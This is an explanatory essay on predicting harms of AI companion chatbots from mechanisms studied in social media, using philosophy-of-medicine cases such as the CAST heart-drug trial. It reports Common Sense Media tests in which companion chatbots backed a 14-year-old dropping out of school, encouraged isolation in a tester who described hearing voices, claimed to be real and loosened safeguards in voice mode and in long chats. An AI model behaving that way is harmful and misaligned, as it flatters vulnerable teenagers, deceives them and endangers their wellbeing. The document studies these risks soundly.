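# Predicting the harms of new AI products from mechanisms known in older media

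## What it means to forecast an AI product's harms by mechanism

Companies release new AI products to millions of people before anyone has measured the products' effects on them. Regulators, charities and researchers who have to judge such a product early often look at what researchers found about a technology with similar features, such as social media, television or newspapers, and predict similar harm. This is a forecast by mechanism, a prediction that a new product will cause a harm because it shares a mechanism with something already studied. The older medium is the technology in which researchers studied that mechanism. Philosophers of medicine have long debated a similar step, from knowing how a drug acts in the body to predicting what it will do for patients.

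### Companion chatbots under test

In April 2025 Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, published risk assessments of "social AI companions", chatbots designed mainly to act as a friend, partner or confidant. Its staff worked with psychiatrists from a mental health laboratory at Stanford. According to Stanford's *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, the investigators posed as teenagers and started conversations with Character.AI, Nomi and Replika. Common Sense Media concluded in *AI Companions Decoded* (2025) that such products pose an unacceptable risk to minors and that nobody under 18 should use them.

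Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) gives detailed results for Character.AI. The testers set up accounts for fictional users, several of them aged 14 or 17, and probed for sexual content, violence, manipulation, abuse, false information, drug use and self-harm. The chatbots contradicted false claims about vaccines, and they generally answered prompts that openly mentioned self-harm with a suicide hotline or another suitable response. But one companion backed a 14-year-old's decision to drop out of school, and another responded with enthusiasm to a camping trip away from people after the tester had described hearing voices and not eating. Some testers found that the limits on teenage accounts seemed to disappear in voice mode. Every test account received messages in which a companion claimed to be real.

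These observations are of a product's replies to adults pretending to be teenagers. No teenagers took part, so the tests did not measure any teenager's mood, friendships or sleep. Common Sense Media's claims about dependence and mental health are inferences about what the replies would do to people, and it words them more tentatively, saying that companions "might intensify" existing conditions and that attachment to them "can become compulsive or addictive".

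The rating has other support besides the inferences. Anyone who thinks a product should never offer explicit sexual role-play to a 14-year-old can object to the replies themselves, without any forecast about loneliness. Common Sense Media also pointed to reported cases, including that of a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after forming an intense bond with a Character.AI companion. Such cases concern real teenagers, but they offer no comparison, so they cannot show how many other users came to harm or what would have happened to the boy without the product.

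### The terms

A **mechanism** is a set of parts and activities organised so that together they produce an effect. In a toilet cistern, rising water lifts a float, the float closes a valve, and the tank stops filling.

**Mechanistic reasoning** means using knowledge of how an intervention or product works to infer that it will have a certain effect. Someone who knows how a toilet cistern works can infer that putting a brick in it will save water, because the brick takes up room that water would otherwise fill.

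**Outcome data** are measurements of what happens to people who use the product, compared with people who do not or who use it differently. For the brick, these would be the water bills of households with and without one.

A **comparative study** compares outcomes between groups with and without an exposure, whether or not the researcher assigns people to the groups at random. For example, a landlord could put bricks in the toilet tanks of half the flats in a building and read every water meter a year later. The bricks may have saved less water than predicted because tenants now flush twice.

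An **analogy** is an inference that two things known to be alike in some ways are also alike in another. For example, a neighbour whose toilet looks like the landlord's expects a brick to work in it because one worked in the landlord's.

**Extrapolation** means applying a causal finding from one population or setting to another. The question of when this is justified is also called external validity. The water company extrapolates if it promises the saving from the landlord's flats to the whole town, including the houses whose toilets have no tank.

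A forecast by mechanism extrapolates a causal finding from an older medium to a new AI product, on the grounds that the same mechanism operates in both. At its best, such a forecast is much stronger than a bare analogy, because it rests on knowledge of how the medium and the product work, while an analogy may rest only on surface resemblance.

Common Sense Media used a mechanism known from social media to argue that AI companions may create emotional dependence. It conceded that there was not yet significant research into whether excessive use of companions does so. But it observed that many companion apps use manipulative design patterns similar to those of social media, and quoted a claim that social media exploits the same neural circuitry as gambling and recreational drugs, linking to a page on the website Addiction Center rather than to a study. It suggested that the risk from companions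 may be higher than from social media because a relationship with a chatbot has no friction. The argument therefore combines a finding about the older medium, a shared mechanism, and an upward adjustment for a difference between the products, but it has no outcome data on dependence among teenagers who use companions.

Common Sense Media set a higher standard for evidence of benefit than for evidence of harm. It set aside a one-week study in which companions reduced loneliness as too short, and added that even four weeks would not be long enough to tell. It may be reasonable to require less evidence for a warning than for a reassurance, because a mistaken reassurance could do far more harm than depriving a teenager of a chatbot. But that is a reason to act on weak evidence, and it does not make the harm any more probable.

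### Why assessors do not wait

Timing is much of the reason to forecast harms by mechanism. A study that enrolled teenagers when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and followed them for three years would have collected its last data in November 2025. By then, 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one regularly, according to the survey in Common Sense Media's *Social AI Companions*. That same month, Character.AI banned open-ended chat for minors, according to Robb's *AI Companions Presentation*. A three-year study of teenagers on Character.AI would have reported on a product that the company no longer offered them.

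*AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) for Virginia's legislature, uses the term "pacing problem" for products changing faster than regulation or rigorous evidence can follow. JCOTS identifies a second obstacle, that the companies hold the data. For example, Torney (2025) told senators in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media* that Common Sense Media's own tests technically violate the terms of service of virtually every major platform it evaluates. He asked that companies disclose their internal research on compulsive use and on the time young people spend with their products. That would be useful, though time spent does not by itself measure harm.

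Some assessors go further, including Prinstein (2025), who testified to a Senate subcommittee for the American Psychological Association in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that "we don't need to wait for long-term studies to act", because decades of research on adolescent development already identify the urgent risks. This is a strong claim about what knowledge of mechanisms can do by itself.

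### The practice in three documents

Testifying for Common Sense Media at the same hearing, on 16 September 2025, Torney (2025) argued in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that "engagement-first design" sets off a chain of harmful effects. The chatbots' replies can discourage users from seeking outside help, because that would mean leaving the platform. The chatbots also bring users back to harmful topics, and their safeguards weaken as a conversation grows because the safety instructions drop out of the model's working memory. This reasoning is mechanistic and hardly refers to older media. Testers can check parts of it on the product itself, for example by holding a long conversation to see whether the safeguards weaken.

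In written answers a month later, Torney said that affirmation from a chatbot gives a "predictable dopamine hit" that drives repeated use, much as "likes" do on social media, but is more personalised and potentially more potent. Prinstein had drawn the same parallel at the hearing. Adolescents' craving for social reward matures before their impulse control, and he argued that likes and sycophantic praise both exploit this gap.

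Prinstein also linked chatbots to friendship, arguing that every hour adolescents spend talking to a chatbot is an hour in which they are not developing social skills with other humans. This is close to true, but using it to forecast lost friendship assumes that the hour would otherwise have gone to other people, when it might have gone to television or homework. He was careful to name differences between chatbots and social media, such as that people often do not know they are dealing with AI and that most parents have no experience of chatbots. Every difference he names in these passages suggests more harm, though others might suggest less. For example, a chatbot praises a user in private, whereas classmates can see the likes on a social media post.

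The Virginia study, from August 2026, is more cautious. JCOTS lists design features of chatbots (sycophancy, tactics that prolong a conversation, obstacles to leaving) beside the harms that researchers have associated with them, and notes that a more established body of research links engagement-maximising design to bad outcomes on social media. It also states that there is little evidence of population-level causal effects for chatbots, and that the evidence on social media is also unsettled. The explicit lessons it draws from social media are about policy: companies' voluntary commitments have mostly failed, science alone does not deliver timely solutions, and missing public data has delayed action. These lessons compare two regulatory histories and could all be correct even if chatbots affected teenagers quite differently from feeds, so they do not support a forecast about loneliness.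 JCOTS instead bases its case for legislation on the extreme harms that some individual users have suffered and on the need for more information.

Torney and JCOTS also describe different mechanisms. Torney describes a predictable dopamine hit, while JCOTS attributes part of the pull of chatbots to varied and unpredictable replies, which it compares to the rewards of a game. Both accounts may be right, perhaps for different users, but a study that confirmed one mechanism in an older medium would be no evidence for the other.

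The third document, *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026), synthesizes research and expert opinion on users aged 13 to 18. The mechanism it borrows from older media acts earlier in the causal chain, on the company's decisions rather than the user's brain. Recommender systems, which choose what a social media feed shows, treat likes, shares and watch time as proxies for value, and companies tune the systems to raise them. If chatbot makers follow the same logic, she argues, they will have an incentive to make chatbots warmer and more agreeable, whether or not this serves the user.

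She takes her account of what happens to the user from developmental psychology. Adolescents learn from social friction. When a friend reacts unexpectedly, the mismatch prompts them to revise a belief or change how they behave. A chatbot that always agrees removes occasions for this. Only her other mechanism, about incentives, comes from social media, so an assessor could accept that one and still doubt the one about friction.

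Neugnot-Cerioli's evidence includes a workshop in which specialists compared two answers to a teenager who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both gave nearly the same practical advice, but one added sympathy, an invented childhood memory and an invitation to keep talking. Participants consistently judged that version riskier. Their expectations are useful evidence, but they are not data on outcomes. She cautions that findings on adults do not automatically generalise to adolescents, and that the workshop's results do not prove causal effects on long-term outcomes. She considers structured expert judgement a necessary complement while long-term studies are missing.

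### A companion chatbot for teenagers

Suppose a company launches a companion chatbot for teenagers. The chatbot remembers what a user wrote last month, agrees with most of what they write, and messages them when they have been away for a day. The company compares versions of the chatbot and keeps whichever gets more minutes of use. After six months it has two million users aged 13 to 17 (all figures in this example are illustrative). Nobody has compared them with teenagers who do not use it.

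An official who must advise on the chatbot receives a forecast that teenagers will use it heavily because the company designs it for engagement, that heavy use will leave them less time with friends, and that this will make them lonelier. The evidence offered for the forecast is research on social media feeds, which companies also design for engagement.

Existing surveys do not settle whether AI companions harm teenagers' social lives. In Common Sense Media's survey, 80% of teenagers who used companions still spent more time with real friends than with the chatbot, but that figure would include a girl who has cut her time with friends from fifteen hours a week to nine and spends four with the chatbot. Prinstein cites research in which adolescents who use AI for companionship are lonelier than others, but the same result would appear if lonely teenagers sought out companions and the companions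 had no effect.

The official could wait for a comparative study, but by then the product may have several million more users or may no longer exist in its present form. The official could instead rely on the forecast, but that makes sense only if findings about feeds are informative about a chatbot, which replies to its users. Under what conditions does evidence about the older medium support a forecast about the new one?

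## Write the forecast as a chain of causal steps

The forecast that the companion chatbot will make teenagers lonelier contains several causal claims, and research on social media feeds may be relevant to only some of them. Nobody can tell how far the research supports the forecast without separating the claims.

### Howick's two requirements

In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning* (2011), the philosopher Jeremy Howick defines mechanistic reasoning in medicine as a chain or web of inferences from an intervention, through the relevant mechanisms, to an outcome that patients care about, meaning that they feel better or live longer.

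On this account, a true description of a mechanism is not yet evidence that an intervention works. Howick's example is hormone replacement therapy, which doctors once prescribed widely in the belief that it protected women's hearts. A physiologist can correctly describe how oestrogen binds to receptors on cells without knowing whether women who take oestrogen tablets will have fewer heart attacks. To predict that they will, someone has to infer that the oestrogen in the tablet reaches the receptors, that the binding lowers blood fats, widens blood vessels and makes clots less likely, and that these changes prevent heart attacks. Each inference requires knowing how the mechanism behaves when the drug acts on it. Doctors had this reasoning and observational studies that agreed with it, but a randomised trial in 2002 suggested that the treatment did harm.

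Much of what assessors cite about chatbots is this kind of description. Prinstein's point about adolescents' craving for social reward may well be true, but it is evidence about loneliness only if someone infers how a chatbot's praise affects that craving, what the teenager does next, and how this affects their friendships.

Howick would accept mechanistic reasoning, sometimes even without a comparative study, if it meets two requirements. The first is that knowledge of the mechanisms is "not incomplete", meaning that researchers have identified the mechanisms linking the intervention to the outcome and established how they behave under the intervention. He grants that no evidence is perfect, so in practice the chain must have no important gap. The reasoning about the brick in the cistern had such a gap because it left out how often tenants flush.

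The second requirement is to allow explicitly for chance and complexity. Researchers understand fairly well how smoking causes lung cancer, yet many smokers never get it. A drug may also act by several routes, some helpful and some harmful. Howick cites a list of 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

A forecaster without outcome data must rely mostly on known mechanisms, though philosophers disagree about whether establishing causation requires knowing the mechanism.

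### The heart drugs

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra beats in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress the beats, such as encainide and flecainide. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) sets out their reasoning: the patient swallows the drug, the gut absorbs it, the blood carries it to the heart, the drug changes the heart's electrochemical activity, extra beats become rarer, and so fewer patients die suddenly.

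Most of this was correct, but no trial had shown that suppressing the beats saved lives. When the results of such a trial came out, more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs, according to the manufacturers' estimate reported in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989).

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial recruited heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused mild symptoms or none. Doctors first gave each patient a study drug openly and recorded the heartbeat. According to the sponsor's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, patients entered the randomised comparison only if they tolerated the drug and their extra beats fell by at least 80%. The investigators then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. So in every patient compared, the drug had already produced each effect the reasoning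 required except the last.

In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving the two drugs. By then, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The final report, by Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, has slightly larger totals:

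| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the excess deaths were from arrhythmia, the very thing the drugs were supposed to prevent. Echt and colleagues could not say by what mechanism the drugs had killed people. (Some later accounts, including that of Howick and colleagues, give death rates of 4.5% and 1.2%. In the preliminary report those figures combine deaths from arrhythmia with cardiac arrests that patients survived.)

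Sung and Holman (2023), in *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, observe that every side in the debate about mechanisms thinks this case supports its own view. Howick blames incomplete knowledge of the mechanisms. Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanisms*, reply that doctors paid too little attention to mechanistic evidence, because there was little reason to think that reducing arrhythmia was a good stand-in for reducing deaths. Holman blames the influence of drug companies.

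A forecaster does not have to choose between these readings, since all three are compatible with the same diagnosis, that nobody had established that fewer extra beats would lead to fewer deaths. The reasoning also left out a danger that doctors could have known about, which was that the drugs could worsen the heart's rhythm in some patients. Maloney notes that the drugs' official labelling already listed this risk and that advertisements in medical journals had played it down.

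### The goitre

Howick's example of good mechanistic reasoning is the treatment of goitre, an enlarged thyroid gland in the neck. A large goitre can press on the windpipe and make breathing difficult. Studies of patients had shown that radioactive iodine shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Howick argues that, given how breathing works, the treatment must improve breathing, at least in the longer term. He writes that researchers ran a trial anyway and found, unsurprisingly, that it did, and he wonders whether the trial was ethical.

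The trial he cites, *Recombinant Human Thyrotropin-Stimulated Radioiodine Therapy of Large Nodular Goiters Facilitates Tracheal Decompression* (Bonnema, Nielsen and colleagues, 2008), is more complicated than that. All 29 patients received radioactive iodine. A day earlier, 14 had received a hormone meant to strengthen the treatment, and 15 a placebo. After a year, the narrowest part of the windpipe was about 31% larger in cross-section in the hormone group, and those patients could breathe in faster. The placebo group showed no significant change in either measure.

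A group of 15 could be too small to show a modest improvement. *The feasibility of high dose iodine 131 treatment* (1999) followed 23 patients with very large goitres, without a control group. A year after treatment with radioactive iodine alone, the patients did breathe better, and their goitres were a third smaller on average. But how much a patient's goitre shrank did not correlate with the change in their windpipe.

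Howick was probably right about the direction of the effect, and his chain is still much better than the one for the heart drugs. A goitre that presses on the windpipe is itself the obstruction, whereas extra heartbeats may be only a sign of a damaged heart. But he doesn't say how much a goitre has to shrink before the patient breathes better. The timing of the measurement also matters, because in the 1999 study the windpipe became 9% narrower in the first week before it widened.

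### Minutes of use as a surrogate

Extra heartbeats served as a **surrogate outcome**, a measure used in place of the harm or benefit itself. Researchers use surrogates because they are quicker and cheaper to measure than deaths. For a companion chatbot, the obvious surrogates are minutes of use, which the company already records, and the attachment that teenagers report in surveys.

Changing either measure may not reduce loneliness, even if the measure predicts it, just as suppressing extra heartbeats didn't prevent the deaths they predicted. Minutes of use, for example, may predict loneliness only because lonely teenagers seek out the chatbot. If so, a rule that cut those minutes might do nothing for loneliness, or might harm teenagers who have nobody else to talk to.

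Surrogates can also miss an effect. Maloney points out that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, improved survival after a heart attack, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra heartbeats. Similarly, a chatbot that encourages a girl to stop eating could do serious harm in ten minutes a week, while her usage record would look harmless.

A surrogate can also mislead because it is often available only for the people who remain. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* describes a small trial of lorcainide, another drug for heart rhythm. After six weeks, 9 of the 48 patients on the drug had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. Among the patients whose hearts the researchers could still record, 2 of 24 on the drug had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. The researchers concluded that the drug was an effective antiarrhythmic, but added that they had not designed the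 trial to evaluate survival. Similarly, a survey of a chatbot's current users leaves out the teenagers who have quit, including any whose parents deleted the app after a crisis.

To trust a surrogate, an assessor needs evidence, ideally from several trials, that changing it also changes the outcome. Regulators often lack this evidence even for drugs. *Many non-oncologic surrogate markers lack meta-analyses linking them to outcomes* (Craven, 2024) reports on a study in the medical journal JAMA of the surrogates outside cancer that the US Food and Drug Administration lists as usable in drug trials. For over half of these surrogates, Joshua Wallach and colleagues found no meta-analysis of trials relating a treatment's effect on the surrogate to a clinical outcome.

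The company in the running example could easily collect such evidence when it compares versions of its chatbot. If it gave each version's users a loneliness questionnaire three months later, it would learn whether the versions that increase the time people spend chatting also make them lonelier.

### A forecast that could turn out wrong

A testable forecast has seven parts: a product feature, the behaviour it leads to, an intermediate change in the user's life, the harm, the population, the period and the comparison. The official's forecast might then look like this (all figures are illustrative):

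| Part | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Product feature | The chatbot remembers past conversations, agrees with most of what users write and messages them after a day away |
| Behaviour | Users talk to it for an average of at least an hour a day |
| Intermediate change | They spend at least three hours a week less with friends, and their friendships weaken |
| Harm | Their average score on a loneliness questionnaire is at least 3 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
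| Population | Teenagers aged 13 to 17 who sign up for the chatbot |
| Period | Six months after they sign up |
| Comparison | Teenagers who sign up at the same time and whom the company places at random on a six-month waiting list |

People tend to leave out the last three parts. The population matters because an effect can differ between groups. For example, some researchers try to reconcile the conflicting results on hormone replacement therapy by proposing that it protects the heart only in women in their fifties, since many women in the randomised trial were over 60.

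The comparison matters because teenagers' loneliness changes for many reasons, such as a new school or the summer holidays. If the official compared users with teenagers who never wanted a chatbot, the result would mix the chatbot's effect with whatever led the users to sign up. Comparing users with teenagers on the waiting list avoids this problem, but it only tests the chatbot as a whole. To find out whether the daily messages cause the harm, the company would have to compare the chatbot with a version that does not send them.

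The chain behind the forecast has five steps:

1. The features lead teenagers to talk to the chatbot for an hour a day or more.
2. At least three of those seven hours a week come out of time with friends.
3. The lost time weakens their friendships.
4. The chatbot does not make up for what the friendships gave them.
5. The remaining loss is large enough to raise loneliness by 3 points after six months.

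The forecast that the official received left out the fourth step. Research on feeds is least informative about this step, because a feed does not reply to a teenager who has had a bad day. The research is more likely to help predict how engagement features affect time spent and what people give up to make room for it.

### The arithmetic

Suppose the official thinks each step is 80% likely, given that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the forecast is about twice as likely to fail as to come true. If each step is 90% likely, the probability rises to 59%. To be 80% sure of the whole forecast, the official would have to be nearly 96% sure of each step.

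The 33% is the probability that the forecast as written comes true, not the share of the two million users who will become lonelier. Even if all five steps hold on average, only some users will be lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

Writing a forecast out in more steps doesn't make it less likely. A step with a probability of 80% can be split into two of about 89% each, and their combined probability is still 80%. Doubt about the steps lowers the forecast's probability, but a good story can hide that doubt. Parkkinen and colleagues write that many harmful treatments often had little more behind them than a psychologically compelling story about a mechanism. Details help to make a story compelling, but each one is another thing that may be false.

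If each step's probability is estimated given that the earlier steps hold, multiplying them gives the exact probability of the whole chain, however the steps are related. If each step is estimated by itself, multiplying is correct only if the steps are independent, which Howick warns we cannot assume of mechanisms. For example, if each of the five steps is 80% likely by itself, the probability that all of them hold could be anything from 0 to 80%. It is 80% if the steps all hold or all fail together, and 0 if at least one step fails in every case.

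Steps are positively correlated when they depend on a common assumption. Suppose there is a 75% chance that teenagers treat the chatbot as a real friend, and each step is 95% likely if they do and 35% likely if they don't. Each step is then still 80% likely on its own, but the probability that all five hold is 58%.

Correlation can also make the forecast less likely. The teenagers who talk to a chatbot for an hour a day may be mostly those with few friends, who have less time with friends to lose. The official might think a new hobby is 80% likely to reduce an average teenager's time with friends, but only 40% likely to do so for these teenagers. The probability of the first two steps together would then be 32% instead of 64%.

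The same harm may also arrive by more than one route, which is why Howick speaks of a web as well as a chain. For example, late-night conversations might make teenagers sleep less, and tired teenagers might withdraw from other people and become just as lonely. Suppose each of these two steps is 70% likely given heavy use. The sleep route then has a probability of 49%, compared with 41% for the route through lost time with friends. If the two routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one operates is 70%. Multiplying by the 80% chance of heavy use gives an overall probability of 56%.

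So loneliness can be much more likely than any single route to it. But both routes depend on heavy use, so adding more routes that also depend on it could not raise the total above 80%. The calculation also leaves out any way the chatbot makes teenagers less lonely, which could cancel the harm.

These percentages are rough estimates, so the second digit means little. They are mainly useful for showing which steps are most uncertain. If the official is 95% sure of each of four steps but only 40% sure that the chatbot fails to make up for lost friendship, the total is again 33%, but now the official can see which step to study first.

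### Short chains

Some forecasts need only a short chain. Suppose an image tool can turn a photograph of a real person, such as a user's classmate, into a realistic nude. The forecast that the tool will harm people has two steps. The tool can produce such pictures, and some users will make them of people who have not agreed to it. A tester can check the first step in an afternoon with a photograph of a consenting adult. The second is close to certain if the company advertises the tool for this purpose. If the official gives the steps probabilities of 99% and 95%, the probability of both is about 94%.

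The chain is short because making the picture already wrongs the person in it. The forecast does not depend on research on older media, how adolescent brains develop, or how teenagers spend their evenings. Predicting how many people will become victims is a separate, harder problem.

The length of a chain depends on the harm, so one product can have both short and long chains. Someone might predict that the image tool will make girls afraid to post photographs, so they will take less part in their classmates' social lives and end up with fewer friends. That forecast needs as much evidence as the one about loneliness and chatbots. The forecast that a companion chatbot will sometimes give a teenager dangerous advice has a short chain, and Common Sense Media's testers have already seen companions give such advice to adults posing as teenagers. An official could require the company to fix that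 now, without waiting for evidence on the five steps of the loneliness forecast.

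## Check that the mechanism was established in the older medium

The official took the middle steps of the forecast from research on social media feeds: heavy use takes time away from friends, and the lost time makes teenagers lonelier. If feeds don't have this effect, the research gives no reason to expect it of a chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that the official is 60% sure that feeds make teenagers lonelier in this way, and 80% sure that the chatbot would do the same if feeds do. The probability that both are true is 48%. The chatbot might make teenagers lonelier even if feeds don't, but the official would need other evidence to think so.

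A plausible mechanism is easy to mistake for an established one. Doctors once advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts, because a baby lying on its back seemed more likely to choke on vomit. According to Parkkinen and colleagues, later studies comparing groups of babies found that this advice had caused tens of thousands of deaths. Anyone who had used the choking mechanism to advise parents about a new kind of cot would have repeated the mistake.

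### Does a causal claim need a mechanism?

In 2007 the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that a causal claim in the health sciences needs two kinds of support. Researchers must show that the outcome varies with the cause, such as that smokers get lung cancer more often than non-smokers. They must also show that a mechanism links the two. Without a mechanism, the correlation may not be causal. Stork numbers and births, for example, could be correlated because storks happened to nest where birth rates were high.

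Russo and Williamson appealed to three episodes in the history of medicine, which Howick summarises. In the nineteenth century, Ignaz Semmelweis had figures indicating that antiseptic procedures would reduce deaths from childbed fever, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because there was no germ theory to explain them. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill linked smoking to lung cancer, but the link gained full acceptance only once the mechanism was known. When Robin Warren and Barry Marshall proposed that the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* causes stomach ulcers, colleagues practically laughed at them until they could explain how it does so.

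Howick draws the opposite lesson from the same episodes. Many mothers and babies died while doctors waited for a reason to believe Semmelweis, and governments could have acted on smoking much earlier. What persuaded doctors in the past is a poor guide to what should have persuaded them. He also cites treatments that doctors accepted without knowing the mechanism. People took aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not understand general anaesthesia well.

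Having both kinds of evidence is no guarantee either. Bloodletting was supported by a mechanism, the theory of the four humours, and by observations of patients who recovered afterwards, but both were bad evidence. Howick concludes that the quality of the evidence matters more than the number of kinds.

One trial seems to be a problem for Howick's view. In 2000 an investigator randomly divided 3,393 patients who had been in hospital between 1990 and 1996, and had someone pray for one group. The patients in that group had had significantly shorter fevers and hospital stays, years before the prayer. Howick argues that ordinary standards for trials are enough to reject this result, without appealing to the fact that no mechanism could produce it. He points out that the prayer made no significant difference to deaths, that the investigator may have picked the two favourable outcomes from many,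 and that the differences were tiny.

Williamson answered in a letter that Howick had misunderstood the thesis. He said it requires evidence that a linking mechanism exists, which a randomised trial can supply without showing how the mechanism works. Howick could not see how, unless one assumes that every effect in a trial has a mechanism behind it, in which case the trial alone would be enough. Parkkinen and colleagues, who include Russo and Williamson, now accept that trials alone can sometimes establish a causal claim, if several large, independent and well-run ones agree on a large effect, but they think this is rare. *A Dilemma for the Russo–Williamson Thesis* (2024) argues that defenders of the thesis must still either deny a plausible counterexample or weaken the thesis and lose their favoured account of how causal claims explain things in medicine.

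The two sides are now close enough that choosing between them makes little difference to most decisions about drugs. It makes even less difference to a forecast by mechanism, which needs the mechanism even if Howick is right. Doctors knew from a century of experience that aspirin relieves pain, but they couldn't learn from that which other pills would. Similarly, a flawless trial might prove that feeds make teenagers lonelier. If feeds did this by showing teenagers photographs of parties they missed, the result would be no evidence about a chatbot, which doesn't show them such photographs. A study that measures only use and loneliness can establish that an older medium does harm, but an assessor can't learn from it what to look for in a new product.

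### Grading the evidence

Parkkinen and colleagues separate studies of a proposed cause and its outcome from studies of an intermediate step. For example, a survey of hours on Instagram and feelings of loneliness covers the cause and the outcome, while an experiment that cuts teenagers' time on Instagram and records whether they see their friends more tests a step between them. The experiment would do both if it also measured loneliness.

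Some researchers rate the quality of a body of evidence, from high to very low, by how likely further research is to change confidence in the claim. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 75% likely, but someone has an unopened report that will move the figure to either 50% or 100%. The claim is not yet established, because confidence in it is too unstable, even at 75%.

The quality of the evidence and the confidence it warrants together determine the status of the claim:

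| Status | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Established | High-quality evidence warrants high confidence |
| Provisionally established | Moderate-quality evidence warrants high confidence |
| Arguable | Evidence of at least moderate quality makes the claim much more credible than its negation, or low-quality evidence warrants high confidence |
| Speculative | None of the other grades applies |

Three further grades, from "arguably false" to "ruled out", mirror the top three for claims that the evidence counts against.

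An assessor grades a mechanism by asking how well researchers understand the methods behind each study, whether independent methods give the same result, and whether the mechanism appears in different settings. The mechanism also has to operate in enough people to account for the size of the difference in outcomes. If Instagram caused the friendships of only a handful of teenagers to collapse, the mechanism would exist, but it would be too rare to explain a difference between millions of heavy and light users.

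The causal claim receives the lower of two grades, one for the correlation and one for the mechanism. If the link between heavy feed use and loneliness is established, but lost time with friends is only a speculative explanation for it, then the claim that feeds cause loneliness by reducing time with friends is also speculative.

*The feasibility and malleability of EBM+* (Williamson, 2021) discusses the objections that the programme behind this method is not feasible and that its results depend on subjective choices. The second objection seems partly right, since two careful assessors could disagree about whether evidence is of moderate or low quality. But assessors who skip the grading still make these judgements and don't disclose them. An official with little time could use just three grades, calling a mechanism well supported if studies of the step agree, disputed if they conflict or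 cover only part of it, and weak if the case rests mainly on opinion or on studies of only the start and end of the mechanism.

### Does social media harm teenagers?

Most forecasts about companion chatbots draw on research on teenagers and social media, and researchers disagree sharply about what that research has found. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his collaborator Zach Rausch make the most prominent case for harm in a chapter of the World Happiness Report (2026), which they summarise in *The Case Against Social Media*, published in their newsletter, After Babel. They present seven lines of evidence: reports from young people; reports from parents, teachers and clinicians; company documents; and four kinds of academic study.

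The testimony and the documents are most convincing about direct harms, which involve few causal steps and don't depend on a theory of the adolescent brain. In Instagram's internal research, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. An employee of Snap, which owns Snapchat, wrote that the company received about 10,000 reports a month of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images).

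Testimony is much weaker evidence about depression. In a study by Meta, the owner of Instagram, 81% of more than 1,000 clinicians said that social media makes their patients' anxiety disorders worse. Clinicians know a great deal about anxious teenagers, but they see few healthy ones to compare them with, and they can't observe how the same patient would have fared without a phone.

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that heavy social media users have worse mental health than light users. In a 2019 study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds, Kelly and colleagues found that depression was roughly twice as common among those who used social media for at least five hours a day as among those who used it for under an hour. Among girls, the ratio was 2.65 for this difference in use and 1.22 for poverty. In a 2022 meta-analysis, the odds of depression were 13% higher for each additional hour of daily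 use, which compounds to about 84% over five hours if the increase is the same for every hour.

Other researchers find almost no link in the same kind of data. Hancock and colleagues combined 226 studies in 2022 and found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being. Haidt and Rausch object that this average blends depression with different things, such as social well-being, and that the same meta-analysis found correlations of 0.18 for anxiety and 0.13 for depression. The objection is fair, but a correlation of 0.13 still means that social media use accounts for less than 2% of the variation in depression. A small correlation across all teenagers is compatible with a doubled risk among the heaviest users, so the disagreement is partly about which figure to report.

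We can't tell from these figures whether social media makes teenagers depressed or depressed teenagers spend longer on social media. Studies that follow teenagers over time help a little. Haidt and Rausch cite one of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, in which heavy use predicted later increases in symptoms such as anxiety and depression. Some other studies find that use and symptoms each predict the other. Something else, such as trouble at home, could also cause both.

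Experiments deal with this problem better. According to After Babel, a meta-analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2025) of 32 randomised experiments found that cutting social media use reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. Most lasted only a week or two, and the participants were mainly young adults. Participants knew whether they had cut back, so some may have felt better because they expected to.

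For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) paid thousands of American users to leave either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election, and compared them with users who left for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. An improvement of 0.06 would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. The participants were adults in a tense political season, so the results may not apply to students during a school term.

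Haidt and Rausch's seventh line of evidence compares regions that got fast internet early with regions that got it later, in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. Mental health worsened with the arrival of broadband, mostly among young people and especially young women. This is the only line of evidence that covers the effects of a whole community changing at once. But broadband also brought games, pornography and streaming, so these studies can't isolate the effect of social media, let alone of one mechanism within it.

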